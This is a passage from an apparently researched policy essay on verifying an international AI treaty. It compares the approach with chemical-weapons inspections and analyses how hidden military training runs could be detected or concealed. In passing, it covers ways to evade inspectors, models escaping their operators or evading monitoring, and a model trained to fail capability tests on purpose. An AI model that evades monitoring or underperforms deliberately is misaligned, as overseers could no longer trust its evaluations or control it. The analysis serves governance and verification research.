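3. The inspectors reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. They record departing traffic and may inspect vehicles, but not the people who leave or their private cars.
4. The two sides negotiate over what the inspectors may see. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their landing.

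Those negotiations follow the rules of managed access, under which the host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is innocent, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

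No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one did not stop Syria, which kept an illegal programme for years while any member could have demanded an inspection. But it may have deterred others from cheating, which could partly explain the lack of requests. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits the authority to hold such inspections with a crucial role in the treaty's effectiveness.

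Governments have obvious reasons not to request an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused government then has about five days to remove the evidence. If the inspectors found nothing, a guilty government would appear innocent. The accused government could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military laboratories. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection.

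States can also take a milder step, such as asking the council to clarify a suspicion. Sudan's army is accused of using chlorine in the civil war, and governments have exchanged letters and held talks under the council's supervision. The OPCW stated in March 2026 that it had no authority to investigate on its own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that in November member states left Sudan out of Africa's new group of council members. There has still been no challenge inspection.

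*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. An inspection might not have helped, because OPCW inspectors had visited one of the bombed sites, the Barzah research centre, twice in the previous year and reported no breach.

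There has been no challenge inspection in almost thirty years, so the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits that need no accusation. The 1987 missile treaty set such quotas, and American and Soviet inspectors used them routinely.

### What the inspectors achieved

Member states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them under OPCW verification. No other treaty has eliminated as large a share of a class of weapons under inspection. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline. Of 97 declared weapons factories, the owners demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 weapons-related inspections and 4,891 inspections at industrial sites in more than 80 countries.

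Inspections of industrial sites are infrequent, however. In 2014 the American Chemical Society counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, and at 2025's rate of 200 inspections a year, visiting each once would take about 25 years. Inspectors visit the riskier plants more often. The OPCW warned in March 2026 that rising travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing that year's plan. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

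These totals also cover only what governments chose to declare.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that all the chemicals Syria had declared had been destroyed.

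But the OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Its experts began reporting gaps and contradictions in 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents. The attacks also continued, and OPCW investigators have attributed several to Syrian government forces, most recently in a January 2026 report on a 2016 attack in which a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council.

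Inspectors gained wide access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. They now think more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of them and resolved 7 of the 26 issues. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria had regained its voting rights in July (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)).

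Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. Poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026, when Syrian officials reported that the cylinders were missing. The next day, the officials said that someone had removed the cylinders in December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found pieces that might have come from the cylinders.

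Verification partly worked in Syria, although the case is often described as a failure. Inspectors found inconsistencies in Syria's chemical weapons declaration within about a year, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. But the inspectors had no power to make Syria explain the inconsistencies, and they would have had even less leverage over a great power with its own Security Council veto.

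### Novichok and the lag of lists

From the 1970s, Soviet chemists secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, revealed it in the Russian press in 1992 and was arrested. Governments were then finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its schedules did not include the new agents. Russia did not declare any, and in 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared.

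In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In November 2019 the member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the convention came into force, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and almost 28 years after Mirzayanov's revelation.

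Novichoks were always illegal as weapons under the general-purpose criterion, but their omission from the treaty's lists of chemicals affected inspections. Factories did not have to declare the agents by name. Under managed access, a host also had the right to restrict sample analysis to listed chemicals, so a sample containing Novichok could have produced a clean result.

The delay was partly deliberate. Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a 2008 book, but some governments preferred not to discuss them because an official list would confirm which molecules were worth making. A treaty that listed forbidden AI methods would create the same dilemma, since naming a training technique as too dangerous to use would also draw attention to it.

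### AI in the chemist's laboratory

AI may make lists of controlled chemicals go out of date faster. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-design company reported changing a program built to avoid toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and designing one is much easier than producing and spreading it.

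The OPCW set up a group of 15 experts to study such developments during 2025. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that AI already speeds up retrosynthesis, working backwards from a desired molecule to the ingredients and steps needed to make it. The same tools could reduce the skill and time needed to design a poison. The group was also concerned about automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. These laboratories reduce the need for hands-on expertise, and so could change the signs that inspectors have learned to look for.

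The experts recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning synthesis, and identify warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access for sensitive questions. They also want it to search for ways to make known weapons from unlisted ingredients. This would reveal gaps in the schedules, but the results would need strict protection because they would amount to instructions for making the weapons.

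AI could help the inspectors too. The group proposed a system that would translate and digitise declarations and search them for inconsistencies. A person would approve each record. None of this would limit AI itself. The convention treats AI like a reaction vessel, as equipment that matters only for the chemicals someone makes with it.

### Fitting the machinery to AI

An AI treaty could copy most of the convention's structure, but some parts would work much better than others.

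| Chemical treaty | AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose criterion | A ban on developing AI for prohibited purposes | Well as law, poorly as a guide for inspectors |
| Schedules | Compute thresholds and lists of dangerous capabilities | Partly, with frequent revision |
| Declared plants | Registered data centres | Well |
| Checking quantities | Adding up chip-hours | Well for large training runs |
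| Permitted tonne | Licensed defensive research | Poorly |
| Managed access | Shielded inspection of computing sites | Well for hardware, poorly for software |
| Challenge inspection | Short-notice visits to suspected sites | Well for chips, poorly for models |
| Verified destruction | Dismantling chips | Well for chips, not at all for models |

The most useful idea to borrow from the convention is its use of a criterion to ban chemicals by purpose and schedules to guide inspections. If an AI treaty relied only on a compute threshold, states would have an incentive to train models just below it. If the treaty also banned AI by purpose, a forbidden military model would be illegal at any size, and inspectors would use the threshold only to decide where to look first. Small projects would remain hard to find, but a state caught with a forbidden one could not claim to have obeyed the rules.

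Sorting AI models into schedules would be harder. The convention depends on the deadliest chemicals having few peaceful uses and the most useful ones making relatively poor weapons. States could ban sarin almost entirely because no industry needed it. A frontier model may be as dangerous as a Schedule 1 chemical and have far wider commercial uses than anything in Schedule 3. A few specialised systems, such as a model trained only to design pathogens or attack nuclear command networks, might fit into Schedule 1, but the general-purpose models that cause most of the worry about loss of control would not.

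The one-tonne limit has no good equivalent for AI, because the danger of a chemical grows with its quantity, while a single copy of a model can do great harm. A treaty could instead limit equipment, as the convention does by limiting vessels to 100 litres. Each country might have one declared site for defensive AI research, with a fixed number of chips and no internet connection. That would limit the size of the models trained there and make a model less likely to escape, but it would not stop the army from taking a finished model out and using it as a weapon. The 180-day notice period would also need to be shorter, since a new generation of models can arrive in that time.

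### Shrouds, samples and files

Managed access would suit counting chips. Suppose a military site has 100 computer halls and the host has hidden undeclared chips in 10 of them. If inspectors choose 20 halls at random, they have about a 90% chance of entering at least one of the 10, even though the host keeps the other 80 halls closed. If the host has hidden all the chips in one hall, the chance falls to 20%, so the method works best against violations too large to fit in a few halls.

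It is much less suitable for checking what the chips are doing. The convention lets a host cover its electronics and log off its computers because they are irrelevant to whether a factory makes nerve gas, but in a data centre they contain the evidence. A host could also stop a forbidden program on receiving notice of an inspection and restart it after the inspectors had left.

Evidence of chemical weapons is harder to destroy than evidence of an AI model. In November 2025, the OPCW took samples in Syria that showed indicators of nerve agents, almost a year after the fall of the government suspected of making them. An operator can overwrite a model completely. Some traces might survive, such as electricity bills, network records and the memories of staff, but none would identify a model as reliably as a breakdown product identifies sarin.

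The timetable for challenge inspections is also better suited to detecting the removal of heavy objects. A host could not easily remove 100,000 chips in five days, since they would fill some 12,500 servers and the inspectors would see the lorries. But someone could carry out a model on a drive in their pocket, and the rules forbid searching people as they leave. Even searching them would not help much, because the host could have sent a copy elsewhere months before.

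Verified destruction, the convention's greatest success, would also work only for AI hardware. Inspectors can watch nerve agent being burned or chips being crushed and know that what was destroyed can't be used again, but if a government deletes a model in front of them, they can't tell whether other copies remain.

Any inspectorate that learned AI secrets would become a target for espionage. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked outside. The OPCW reported in March 2026 that it had blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails since its council's previous session. An AI inspectorate would be safer holding chip counts than descriptions of algorithms, and safest if it never held a model.

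### Why industry agreed

American chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention during the 1980s, and companies in several countries let officials practise inspections at their plants. DESNZ, the British ministry now responsible for the convention, records "intensive consultations" with the country's chemical industry before 1997. Drug companies, by contrast, later resisted inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

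The companies had several reasons. The 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had badly damaged the industry's reputation, and its leaders did not want the public to associate them with poison gas as well. Listed chemicals were a small part of the companies' business. By taking part early, they could also secure high thresholds and protection for trade secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules created a direct commercial reason to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry estimated that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty days before it came into force.

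AI companies might respond to a similar incentive. If members of an AI agreement sold advanced chips only to other members, a country that stayed out would have trouble building large data centres, and its companies would press it to join. This rule would be easier to enforce than the chemical one because only a few firms control the supply of chips. But it would require the United States to sell China chips that it now withholds, and China is developing its own. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding a reward, such as shared access to safe and beneficial AI, because the OPCW attracts members partly by helping them with peaceful chemistry.

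Controls would cost AI companies much more than they cost chemical companies. A chemical manufacturer could lose every Schedule 1 product with almost no effect on its business, whereas frontier models are the main business of the leading AI developers. Even if inspectors learned no trade secrets, a cap on training would limit what these companies could sell. They would have most reason to accept a cap if they feared a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry, or if they wanted to slow down but couldn't while their competitors raced.

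Armed forces are a less promising case, because most generals no longer cared much for chemical weapons by the time the convention was ready, whereas the Pentagon now treats AI as a race it must win. Masks and protective suits had reduced the effect of chemical weapons, the weapons were expensive to store, and the nuclear powers had a stronger deterrent. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985, so the United States gave up little that it still wanted.

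Soldiers disliked gas partly because it could harm the side that used it, a concern that might also apply to AI. At Loos in September 1915, the British released chlorine, and in places the wind blew it back into their own trenches. Any officer could understand what had gone wrong, but evidence that an AI might escape its operators' control is harder to judge, and most of it comes from companies' tests rather than the battlefield.

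## Whether a hidden military programme would be found in time

A government that meant to break a limit on AI would probably use a military base or some other building it had never declared, rather than a registered data centre with foreign cameras inside. Other countries' chance of finding the programme would depend mostly on its size, and they would have to find it early enough to stop it.

### The footprint of a training run

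California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose an army wants to train a model on that scale in secret within 90 days.

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
2. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, spends about 40% of that capacity on useful work. It therefore completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in the time available.
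3. Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives about 32,000 chips.
4. With the servers and network equipment around it, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site draws about 45 megawatts.

Better algorithms keep reducing these numbers. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, while Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The same result would then need:

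| | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts |
| After one year | 5,400 chips, 7.5 megawatts | 10,700 chips, 15 megawatts |
| After two years | 900 chips, 1.3 megawatts | 3,600 chips, 5 megawatts |

The later figures may be too low. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. A small cluster may therefore not get the full benefit. A hidden programme would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, unless it could copy other people's results. But if the army took a year instead of 90 days, it would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts today.

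### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large site without entering it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which the research group updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. In satellite images, analysts saw land clearing begin in October 2023, and they judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because the fans on its cooling towers were moving. At other times they looked for water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside.

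That first building drew 42 megawatts, almost as much as the army's training run would need, and it began operating 20 months after the land was cleared. A rival watching a secret site of this size might get similar warning. A country that cannot buy the best chips is easier to catch because its hardware uses more power for the same work. On Huawei's chips, the run would need nearly 70 megawatts.

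But Huawei was not hiding the construction, which began with an official ceremony. A local government announced progress on one of the buildings, and the analysts also used company disclosures. None of this evidence shows what the chips are computing or for whom.

Satellites are much less useful for finding smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. Data centres above that size stand out because of their cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had only about 500 of them, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. At sixfold annual progress, the army's run would need less than 10 megawatts within a year. At 1.3 megawatts, the site would use no more electricity than many factories, and analysts would have far more buildings to consider.

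False alarms become a serious problem when there are many buildings to check. Suppose there are 100,000 candidate buildings and one contains the hidden site. A method that recognises the site 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms and still have a 10% chance of missing the site.

Electricity records can narrow the search, but armed forces can often generate their own power. Baker and colleagues also suggest using information from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment, but they expect that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find with any of these methods.

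### Following the chips

Sales records can reveal chips that satellite images cannot show. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public information, so intelligence services could do better.

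They would have to do much better, because the army's 32,000 chips are only 0.16% of the world's stock, and 900 chips would be less than 0.005%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-Chinese deal called Plan A. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, enough for nine runs like the army's at the same time. Commenters on *additional research for plan a* cite a median estimate that a secret project in the plan's scenario would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any detection efforts.

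Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring registered chips, preventing the diversion of new chips and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as forbidden runs need less computing power, because inspectors can monitor a registered chip however small the run is. They also found that published proposals focus more on registered sites than on hidden ones.

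If a treaty registered every new chip at the factory, a state that cheated would have to rely mainly on chips it acquired before the treaty began. Those chips would age and fail, but better algorithms could more than make up for the losses. If a tenth of the chips failed in a year while algorithms became six times as efficient, the remaining chips could do the equivalent of 5.4 times as much work as the full stock did at the start. A register is therefore worth starting early, even before states agree on any limits.

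### How long a compute threshold lasts

Some of the best models already need less computation than regulators expected. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post from 凤凰网, adds that many took far fewer.

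In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute misses some highly capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir_Nesov replied there that Anthropic had described most of its models, not all, and that the strongest ones probably used more compute. Whether such agreements would work then depends on how much compute the truly dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows. Kaplan also thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the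 final training run.

Lowering the compute threshold covers more models but makes violations harder to detect. A 90-day training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. A run of the same length at 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, needs about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. Satellites today could not reliably find a site of either size.

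A low cap can still be useful if small violations are harmless. Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations and the treaty bans anything above 10²⁴. Other countries could safely miss small violations as long as they caught anyone who exceeded the cap a hundredfold. If progress cut the computation needed for a dangerous model sixfold each year, this margin would disappear in about two and a half years. At threefold, it would disappear in just over four. Negotiators could lower the cap again, but each reduction would make violations harder to find.

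Developers can now also get better results without more training, by letting a finished model reason for longer, having it try many answers and keeping the best, or running thousands of copies on parts of the same problem. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such methods challenge laws based on the assumption that better models come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

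An army could therefore train a model below the threshold, or steal one, and make it more powerful by running it on more chips. A register would still limit how many chips the army could use, but inspectors at declared sites would have the harder task of checking what an existing model was doing.

### Limiting what models can do

A treaty could limit the abilities of AI systems instead of computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits of this kind in November 2026, though as an industry standard. Companies would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

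The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge quantities of writing and code. Before each fragment of a test text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that comes next. The average of −ln *p* over the text is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. This is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects more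 transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but doubted that a limit could rest on loss alone, because loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

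Even so, according to Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than training compute. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

These problems would be worse between rival armies. Each company now measures loss on its own private code, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's losses look lower. OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, though Kaplan's post discusses placing evaluators inside companies. A military that wanted to pass a test could train its model to fail the difficult questions.

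A limit on capability describes the danger more accurately than a limit on computing operations, but it gives an intelligence service nothing physical to look for. Inspectors cannot test a model until they have found it, so a treaty that limited capability would still need to track chips to find the models.

### Banning the research itself

A few people with a small cluster may be able to develop a new training method. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. They worry about steady progress, which each year makes even smaller clusters dangerous, and about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 7.2 times more efficient, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than today's neural networks might need far less computation. Pachocki, whom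 Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI could help produce a series of large advances in pretraining within months.

The ban would cover research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Besides protecting whistleblowers, the draft treaty includes these checks:

- Each country sets up an agency that tells scientists what is forbidden and punishes violations. Anyone who makes a forbidden discovery by accident can report it securely.
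- International officials interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields.
- They keep track of where these specialists are and who employs them. If several left for the same unknown employer, officials would want to know why.
- Auditors work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.
- Inspectors of permitted training runs look for unfamiliar algorithms, which would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

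These checks would restrict the freedom of people who had done nothing wrong. A scientist might have to account for their movements for decades because of what they know, and an authoritarian government could use the same system to control its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could be abused, but they think the present course is worse, because it could give between one and ten people an obedient superintelligence. They also note that the United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research. That precedent covers a much smaller field than AI, whose researchers publish openly, use ordinary computers and work in almost every industry.

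Armed forces would object because a list of the people who could build a frontier model, with their employers and whereabouts, would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. Israel has killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists, so a government might fear that its specialists would be killed or recruited. Armed forces would also resist permanent auditors for the same reasons they resist inspectors, so states would probably demand exemptions for the laboratories that most worried their rivals.

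The ban would also be hard to enforce. A method that makes a hospital's model cheaper to train may do the same for a weapon's model, so officials would have to decide case by case which work was forbidden. A government could train new specialists whom nobody was tracking or order its scientists to lie. McCandlish notes that AI is starting to do more of the research on algorithms, so a secret programme may need fewer people. Interviews and employment records would then reveal less.

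Even a ban that armies partly ignored could have some value. A programme with 900 hidden chips could run few large experiments, so it would depend heavily on methods that others had published or that it could steal. Plan A instead requires developers to share advances in training, which makes it harder for a company or government to keep a dangerous breakthrough to itself. But sharing also helps hidden programmes, as another user points out in the discussion that backslashN started. Which approach is better depends on whether a secret breakthrough is more dangerous than a secret cluster.

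### The dispute over cryptography

In late 2026 the US government reportedly asked companies to hold back one kind of AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

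Sources disagree about what the government then asked for. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, reportedly asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA disputed such accounts.

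On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat and said newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The companies described restrictions on access to the findings but did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research because, she argued, nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

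The case suggests that governments can seek restraint quickly when they see a specific danger. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A government with this much influence over a few companies might be able to enforce a research ban at home.

The episode is much less encouraging about verification between countries. American journalists with sources in the companies and the government could not establish who had stopped work. A Chinese official would have even less reason to believe an American promise to stop, since the same computers and mathematicians could continue the research without any visible change. The reported request would have left the research with a small team working closely with an agency that breaks foreign codes, rather than ending it.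 Beijing might think the United States was trying to keep a new weapon to itself.

### How weak signals add up

Several detection methods together may find a hidden programme that each alone would probably miss. Suppose that in any year chip records have a 30% chance of exposing one, satellites and power monitoring a 20% chance, and human sources and intercepted messages a 40% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three fail in the first year is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 66% in the first year and 89% over two years.

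These numbers are invented, and assuming the methods are independent overstates the chance of detection, because good security can defeat several methods at once. Suppose half of all hidden programmes are so well protected that nothing ever exposes them, while each method is twice as likely to detect the rest. Each method's average chance of detection is unchanged, but the combined chance falls to 48% in the first year and reaches only 50% after two. Waiting longer hardly helps, because almost all the programmes still hidden after the first year are the well-protected ones.

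Smaller programmes produce weaker signals of every kind. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, a programme with 500 staff has a 39% chance of exposure that year, while one with 50 staff has a 5% chance. A police state can reduce the risk further. The Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for years despite having tens of thousands of staff.

The speed of detection matters even more. If the 66% chance of detection is spread evenly over a year, other countries have only a 24% chance of discovering a programme during a 90-day training run. If they can also watch during construction, which took 20 months for the first part of Horinger, the chance rises to 84%. They should therefore look hardest for construction and chip purchases, before training begins. A programme that uses existing buildings and chips would leave them much less time to detect it.

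An alarm would not prove that a rival had broken the agreement. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a hidden programme. Its intelligence agencies would raise an alarm in 66% of cases if the programme existed and in 10% if it did not. After an alarm, the probability of a violation would be only about 26%, which might justify an inspection but hardly an attack. A year without an alarm would reduce the probability from 5% to about 2%, which might be reassuring enough to preserve an agreement.

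### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about how much uncertainty they could accept while negotiating a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious sites.

In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. He believed American officials had indicated that this would be enough. The United States had earlier demanded many more, and early in 1963 it lowered its demand to seven. Neither leader gave way, because Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy and President John F. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer inspections.

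A simple calculation shows the difference between three and seven inspections. Suppose instruments record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 6% and 14%. Neither three nor seven inspections would reliably catch a single test, but a country usually needed a series of tests to develop new weapons, and each test risked exposure. Better instruments could have improved the odds by showing inspectors where to look.

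In August 1963 the two countries and Britain gave up on a complete ban and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside. It allowed underground tests, which both superpowers continued for more than 25 years. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

States could limit AI in the same way, by banning only training runs large enough to detect from outside. But a training run with a given result becomes harder to detect each year, unlike an explosion in the atmosphere. Missing one violation could also matter much more, because a single training run might produce a model that speeds up all later research. A single secret nuclear test would hardly have changed the balance between two countries that already had thousands of warheads.

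In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, called verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. This is a more practical standard than certainty. For AI, it means that the other side must be able to detect a programme, confirm the evidence and respond before the violator finishes.

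### Breakout

A state could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its registered chips for a forbidden training run. Such a rush to gain a banned capability is called breakout. Other states would notice, but they might not have time to respond. At the speed assumed for the army's run, a million H100s could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, though coordinating them would probably make the run take longer.

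Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of leaving large numbers of chips in use. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and political will.

Plan A would make breakout self-defeating through "mutually assured compute destruction", which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side broke the deal, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the violator's data centres.

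Forethought doubts that a government could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough for the proposal to work. A false alarm could also lead one country to destroy the other's computing industry. It seems unlikely that either military would place its most important computers where its main rival could bomb them. Still, the proposal addresses a danger that a search for secret sites would miss. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, considers the collapse of a deal a bigger risk than a hidden project.

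### Responding to a violation

In his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that discovering a violation achieves little unless the violator fears the consequences. The country that discovers it may not want to act because it doubts its evidence, hopes to save the treaty or cannot persuade its allies.

Scher and colleagues propose responding first with diplomacy and sanctions. These might work against a state that was still building a secret data centre, but would probably take too long once training had begun. States could then try to disrupt the project, but any attack on a nuclear power's computers would risk escalation. A country harmed by the violation could also resume its own training, which might restore the balance but would restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

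Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance how they would respond to each kind of evidence. For example, a gap in the chip records might lead to an inspection within days, and a refusal to admit inspectors might end all chip sales to that country. If the evidence were uncertain, governments could take these steps more easily than they could launch an attack, because they could reverse the steps if the suspicion proved false.

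## Whether military computing sites can be inspected without exposing secrets

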